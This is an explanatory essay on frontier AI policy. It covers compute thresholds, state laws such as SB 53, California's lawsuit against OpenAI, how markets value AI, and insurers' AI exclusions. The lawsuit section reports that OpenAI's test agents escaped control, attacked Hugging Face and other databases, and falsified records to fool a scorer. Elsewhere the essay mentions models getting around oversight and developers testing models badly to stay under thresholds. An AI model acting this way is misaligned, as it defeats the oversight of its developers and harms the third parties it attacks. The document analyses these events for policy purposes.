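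Legislators still had good reasons to base thresholds on computing power. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts but can measure a model's abilities only after building the model. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply in advance and that outsiders can check. A threshold based on hacking ability would be more closely related to the danger, but it would give developers an incentive to test their models badly to stay below the threshold.

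Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes shared limits but thinks loss is a poor basis for them because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety risks. The American laws avoid this problem because they also count the computing used for reinforcement learning.

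According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would combine tests of what a finished model can do and whether it can escape monitoring with a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to companies' internal processes. This would be harder to evade than a single numerical threshold, but a small agency would struggle to administer it. A sensible law could use computing power to decide which models to examine, then use tests of ability to decide which duties apply. The computing threshold would need to be low enough to catch efficient models, and the first examination simple enough for harmless models to pass quickly.

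### Models that a company keeps to itself

Like most product law, the AI Act largely applies once a company supplies a product. It exempts most research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its rules on models can apply somewhat earlier, because a developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training.

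A legal duty that begins when a model is sold would have started too late to cover the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model.

SB 53 deals with such models more directly. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. By default, developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months. The frameworks New York requires must also cover risks from internal use.

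This is an unusual power for a state to have over software that nobody has bought, but it is limited. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The summaries are also three months apart, while barely two months passed between the first note on the message board and the break-in at Hugging Face. A summary sent in April would have contained nothing about the message board, and the next one might have arrived after the break-in.

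### Regulating the developer like a bank

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie paper by the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes avoiding the threshold problem by regulating companies instead of models. It suggests applying the rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, for example $1 billion a year, whether their latest model took 10²⁵ operations to train or 10²⁷. A regulator would then look at how the whole company manages risk, much as bank supervisors look at more than individual loans.

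The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for this approach. Much of what went wrong, including the shared password and the decision to resume testing, was the company's failure, and an inspector could have found some of it without knowing the model's abilities. Spending is also harder to reduce than training compute, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for researchers and experiments even when each model becomes cheaper.

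A $1 billion spending threshold would leave students and start-ups alone, which answers one of the main objections to licensing every model. But a small company could distil a dangerous model and publish its weights while spending far less than that. A retailer that spent $1 billion on product recommendations might be covered unnecessarily, unless the law added a second condition about the kind of AI a company builds. SB 53 already combines two conditions, revenue and computing power.

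The record of bank supervision is also mixed. The Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had 31 open warnings against Silicon Valley Bank when the bank failed in 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Inspectors need the authority and willingness to make companies fix the problems they find.

### Federal policy and the states

American federal policy on AI rests mainly on presidential orders. In June, Trump signed one on testing models before release. It gives officials no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order's text treats frontier models as a special security concern and lets vendors decide whether to release them, but within weeks the government went further and revoked public access to Fable.

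An earlier order, from 11 December 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

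*Preemption*, the replacement of state law by federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and federal agencies that challenge one in court need a judge to agree. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the state may let companies satisfy its incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones.

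By October 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In his order, the president warned of 50 conflicting state standards, a serious concern for a small company. So far, though, New York has copied much of California's law, and a company that reports an incident within 72 hours will normally meet both states' deadlines. Conflicts are more likely if California makes its safety standards mandatory and New York's new office writes different ones.

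In a speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Trump renamed AI but proposed no special rules for it. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported that American documents would now call it "super intelligence" and that the government would encourage it instead of holding it back. Trump dismissed safety advocates' warnings by comparing them to warnings about climate change, according to Kovac (2026), in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reported that he firmly rejected international supervision. The speech shows that a government can believe AI is unlike anything before it and still want fewer rules, perhaps because it wants to have the technology before its rivals do.

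Other governments went in the opposite direction, but made no binding commitments. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common limits on risk. The Next Web noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported.

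### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general statutes. One is the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements to the public. The other lets officials act against a *public nuisance*, a condition that harms or endangers a whole community, such as air pollution from a factory. Neither statute mentions AI, so the case will test whether ordinary law can deal with agents that attack another company on their own.

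Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This is close to the view of critics such as Sinha, who object when companies describe their own failures as decisions by their software. But the complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". California is applying law used against air pollution to a danger it considers potentially catastrophic.

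According to new allegations in the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, information websites and foreign government databases with health records. He accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with already public material. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

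The first page of the complaint doesn't cite SB 53, which would have been a poor basis for the case. Nobody died, and the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold. SB 53 also covers critical safety incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and thereby makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents falsified records, but they did so to fool a scorer that apparently didn't exist, and lawyers could dispute how much this raised the risk of catastrophe. Even a clear violation would have cost OpenAI at most $1 million.

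Bonta's claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove, since a court can compare OpenAI's promises about containment with its records. The nuisance claim looks harder because Hugging Face is only one company, and California has to show that OpenAI's way of testing endangers the public in general. American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to hold paint companies responsible for lead in old houses, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law was unsuited to regulating products.

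Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones. If California wins, these remedies could matter more than any penalty. An order about future testing would work much like an *ex ante* rule, except that a judge would write it for one company after an accident. Bonta also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. His approach puts the burden on the developer, whereas a policy of resilience would spread it across society.

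This case may take too long to have much effect on the models that prompted it. Californian counties and cities began the lead paint case in 2000 and settled it in 2019 for $305 million. The lead was still in the walls by then, but if this case takes even a quarter as long, OpenAI will have replaced its 2026 models many times before it ends.

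## How investors and insurers classify AI

Investors can't wait for a court or a legislature to decide what AI is. Anyone who buys shares in an AI company is guessing how much it will earn and how soon, and the guess usually starts from an earlier business. Three comparisons are common:

| Comparison | Where the money comes from | Figures to look at | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise software | Subscriptions | Recurring revenue, profit margin, share of customers who renew | Customers leave or need fewer accounts |
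| Railways and electricity | Heavy building first, profits much later | Capital spending, debt, free cash flow, share of capacity in use | Companies build too much |
| Replacement of labour | A share of the wages that customers save | Wage bills, the tasks agents can complete, the price per task | Competition passes the savings on to customers |

Business software attracts investors because serving one more user costs almost nothing. In *Will Salesforce and Adobe Survive the SaaS Apocalypse?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026), Marc Knez of the University of Chicago gives the example of a vendor that charges about $100 a month for each user's account, or *seat*. A company with 100 salespeople would pay about $120,000 a year.

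If the same company pays each salesperson $80,000, its wage bill is $8 million, 67 times its software bill. If AI agents took over a quarter of the work and the developer kept half of the saving, the developer would earn $1 million a year, about eight times the software bill. The third comparison therefore produces much higher valuations. But the wage bill is only an upper limit, and if several developers offer similar agents, they may have to charge little more than the agents cost to run.

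### The fall in software shares

Enterprise software companies lost more than $2 trillion in market value between 28 January and 13 February 2026, according to ION Analytics' *The Wrong Apocalypse*. The trigger was a set of plug-ins that let Anthropic's agent, Claude Cowork, draft legal documents and manage office work.

*AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren't killing SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors feared Anthropic's agents would compete with the agents that software vendors sell, and that customers with fewer employees would need fewer seats. Knez argues that a company could need fewer seats even if it keeps its employees. If 100 salespeople each have an agent that fetches data from Salesforce, the company could technically manage with one seat, which would cut its bill from $120,000 to $1,200. Salesforce can resist because it controls how agents connect to its platform, but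 its customers will push for lower prices.

Kahn thinks investors overreacted. A large manufacturer doesn't want to build and maintain its own personnel software, even if AI writes most of the code, and Claude uses existing business software as a tool. Kahn thinks AI is more likely to hurt software vendors' profit margins, and compares the vendors to gyms, whose best customers are often those who pay and never come. Salesforce now offers its agents at a fixed price for unlimited use, and ServiceNow charges for some of its agents by consumption, so both may earn less from seats that nobody uses.

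ION Analytics' essay calls the investors' reasoning a "substitution fallacy", because an agent that can do a task can't necessarily replace the system around it. Business software also records who approved a payment and who may see a file, and thousands of employees have learned to work with it. Narayanan still expects AI to change such software. He told O'Reilly that developers may eventually generate software for each client instead of selling one product to thousands, but that the change will take decades.

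A software vendor's valuation depends heavily on when it loses profit. If investors want a 10 percent yearly return, losing a dollar of profit 20 years from now reduces the vendor's value today by only 15 cents. The investors who sold in February could be right about where software is heading and still have sold too cheaply, if the losses come later than they expected.

An AI developer deserves to be valued like a software company only if its customers stay, but a business that uses a model through a simple API can often replace it more easily than its HR software. Open-weight models that are a few months behind the leading ones make switching more tempting.

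### Three trillion dollars of commitments

By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. The building boom has made *free cash flow* (cash from operations minus capital spending) negative at Alphabet and Meta. Both can still report profits because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life.

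AI investment looks much more like investment in railways than in software. During Britain's railway mania, Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of line between 1844 and 1846. Companies never built about a third of it, and railway shares lost roughly two thirds of their value by 1850. Britain kept a useful network, but many of its investors did badly. AI investors have less time to recover their money, because a railway line can last for decades and an AI chip may be outdated in five years.

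The spending doesn't show which comparison is correct, because people who expect AI to replace workers would build just as much. If investors wanted a 10 percent yearly return on $3 trillion, AI would have to produce $300 billion a year in profit. That is about seven times Salesforce's entire revenue, but only a little over 2 percent of what American employers pay in wages and salaries.

Anthropic fits all three comparisons. It filed the documents for its share offering in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, as a good software company might. It has also committed about $800 billion to computing, roughly six times the $131 billion it has on hand, so future customers will have to pay for most of it. Mowshowitz interprets its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which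 neither railways nor payroll software could offer.

### Why share prices reveal little about catastrophe

Suppose an AI company will be worth nothing if it causes a disaster and $1 trillion if it doesn't. A 5 percent chance of disaster cuts its expected value by 5 percent, to $950 billion. The cut is the same whether the disaster would cost everyone else $10 billion or $100 trillion, because shareholders can lose only their stake.

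Shareholders can even gain from the danger. If a riskier strategy makes the company 10 percent more valuable when it succeeds but adds a 5 percent chance of ruin, the company's expected value rises by 4.5 percent (1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045). A high share price therefore doesn't rule out a serious risk of catastrophe.

In an AI catastrophe, a pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose money on its other holdings as well as on the AI company. But those other losses hardly affect the price of the AI company's shares, because the fund would suffer them whether or not it had bought those shares.

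Companies must describe their risks when they offer shares to the public. In September 2026, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* described a hypothetical company warning that its products might cause the collapse of civilisation. A month later, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that the risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

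The length of Anthropic's IPO filing is a poor measure of the danger, because lawyers include every risk they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to the public. Chakravorti argues that railway manias gave investors the prospectus and that AI needs a second one for the public. Securities law requires companies to disclose what could reduce the value of their shares, so a company can comply fully without estimating the harm to people who own no shares.

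### Interest rates as a forecast

Share prices are also hard to interpret because rapid growth would raise them and extinction would reduce them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore look at interest rates, which both outcomes should raise. People who expect to become rich or die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract their money.

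In a simple version of the theory,

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ is risk aversion and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, growth is 2 percent and nobody fears extinction, the rate is 3 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI, the rate is 31 percent. They support the link between growth and interest rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts from 89.

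Actual rates are far lower. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year American rate after inflation at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but historically unremarkable. He concluded that investors were not confidently expecting explosive growth in the next few decades, though they might be expecting 5 percent growth and no one could tell. Either transformative AI is far off or investors are badly wrong, a possibility Chow and colleagues acknowledged when they first proposed the test.

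The test is much weaker for extinction. A 10 percent chance of extinction over 30 years is about 0.35 percent a year, so it would add only about 0.35 percentage points to the 30-year rate. Long-term rates have risen by 3 to 4 points since the depths of the pandemic, which Halperin attributes mostly to monetary policy and inflation. An effect of a third of a point would be undetectable within a rise that large. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think extinction is both likely and near, but they can't be used to tell whether investors see a 10 percent risk or none.

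### How bonds react to new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) study changes in interest rates rather than their level. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and tracked US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. To test whether the changes could be due to chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

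Yields, the returns that bonds offer buyers, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier.

The simple theory predicts the opposite if good news about AI makes investors expect faster growth or fear extinction more. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's model implies that each release cut expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the total drop would be 1.5 points in the first case or 2.9 points in the second. Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly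 large and the model's assumptions implausible.

They also checked whether changing fears of extinction could explain everything. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond would both be worthless if everyone were dead, so a change in that risk alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change at long maturities, so something else must have changed too.

Other economists have proposed several explanations:

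- **Public finances:** Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than public spending and so makes government debt safer. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt.
- **Inequality:** AI may enrich people who own shares while people who hold bonds expect to earn less and save more. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, had found that competition for AI wealth would raise interest rates, but a 2026 model by the same economist has AI lowering them.
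- **New goods:** "Economic growth" is not one thing, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out. Someone who expects AI to produce a life-extending drug in 2045 has a reason to save for it, even if that person will be richer by then.

Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which is some evidence against the first explanation. They can't distinguish between the other explanations.

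A more basic objection is that the result depends on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) added open-weight releases, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Whether forecasters had moved their dates earlier or later also made no meaningful difference. If investors were reacting to progress towards general AI, it is hard to see why the licence should matter so much.

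Bond traders seem to react to AI, but no one yet knows what they believe about it, so regulators shouldn't treat calm markets as evidence that AI is safe. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have also debated AI's effect on interest rates.

### Why insurers dislike shared errors

An insurer has more reason than a shareholder to think about disasters, because it collects a fixed premium and gains nothing extra if AI succeeds. It also depends on its customers not all having accidents at once. Suppose 10,000 companies insure themselves against AI errors, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. The average is $100 million a year either way, but the insurer's position depends on whether the errors are independent:

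| | Independent errors | One flaw in a model they all use |
|---|---|---|
| Most years | About 100 claims | No claims |
| Very bad year | About 130 claims, or $130 million | 10,000 claims, or $10 billion |

In the first case, the insurer can charge a little over $10,000 per customer and keep a modest reserve. In the second, it must keep $10 billion available at all times for a disaster that happens about once a century. Most insurers would set a low limit on each policy or refuse to sell the coverage.

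*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives a smaller example. A badly adjusted AI camera on a production line can approve a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

### The new exclusions

Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered its accidents by default, which lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers began to end this in late 2025 by preparing clauses that took effect in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional exclusions from Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts the standard forms for American liability insurance. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A second removes only personal and advertising injury, such as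 libel, and a third applies to policies for products and completed work.

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further and excluded "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. A hospital with that clause in its policy might lose cover because a supplier it didn't know about used AI.

By April, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use Verisk's forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in 49 states by mid-year. One filing can apply to many policies or to none, so this figure doesn't measure how many customers are affected. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that insurers were still deciding how broad to make their exclusions.

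The wording will cause disputes. American courts often interpret "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link, though they also tend to read ambiguous exclusions in the customer's favour. If a hospital manager asks a chatbot to write the cleaning rota and a patient slips on a floor that nobody mopped, the insurer and the hospital could dispute whether the injury arose out of generative AI. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", which could include much ordinary software.

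The exclusions apply only to general liability policies, and Jones Day (2026) points out that other policies may still pay. Cyber insurance might cover a failed logistics system, for example, and directors' insurance might cover a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about AI. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported that some insurers in Britain now explicitly cover AI.

These exclusions don't show that insurers consider AI abnormal. Lyons notes that insurers excluded hacking from standard policies 20 years ago and then sold separate cyber insurance. Companies such as Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo are already beginning to offer specialist AI cover. But Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no replacement cover from *admitted* insurers, those licensed by state regulators. Testudo planned to insure companies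 that use other firms' AI, but not the developers, who were supposed to rely on existing policies for technology errors. Libel by a chatbot is becoming an ordinary insurable risk, unlike a pandemic started with a model's help.

### When the state stands behind the insurer

Governments have dealt with uninsurable disasters before. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not offer enough cover for nuclear power. A plant's operator must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to handle the rest.

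The arrangement easily covered the roughly $71 million in payments that followed Three Mile Island. It would not have covered the cost of Fukushima, which the Japanese government expects to be about ten times the American limit. Critics therefore call the limit a subsidy. But the arrangement also gives each owner a financial reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants, and the industry set up its own inspection body within a year of Three Mile Island.

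Terrorism became hard to insure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers more than $30 billion. Many insurers excluded it from their policies, and builders then had trouble borrowing for large projects. A law that Congress passed in 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses. The government now pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a total of $100 billion a year for government and insurers together. The programme paid no claims in its first two decades, but it kept cover available.

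A similar scheme for AI could require each of five leading developers to contribute up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them. The resulting $50 billion would compensate victims of five attacks as costly as NotPetya, but it would cover only 0.05 percent of the damage from a $100 trillion pandemic. The developers would have a reason to inspect one another. The government would also have to inspect them, as it does nuclear plants, because a company that knows taxpayers will cover its worst losses has less reason to avoid them.
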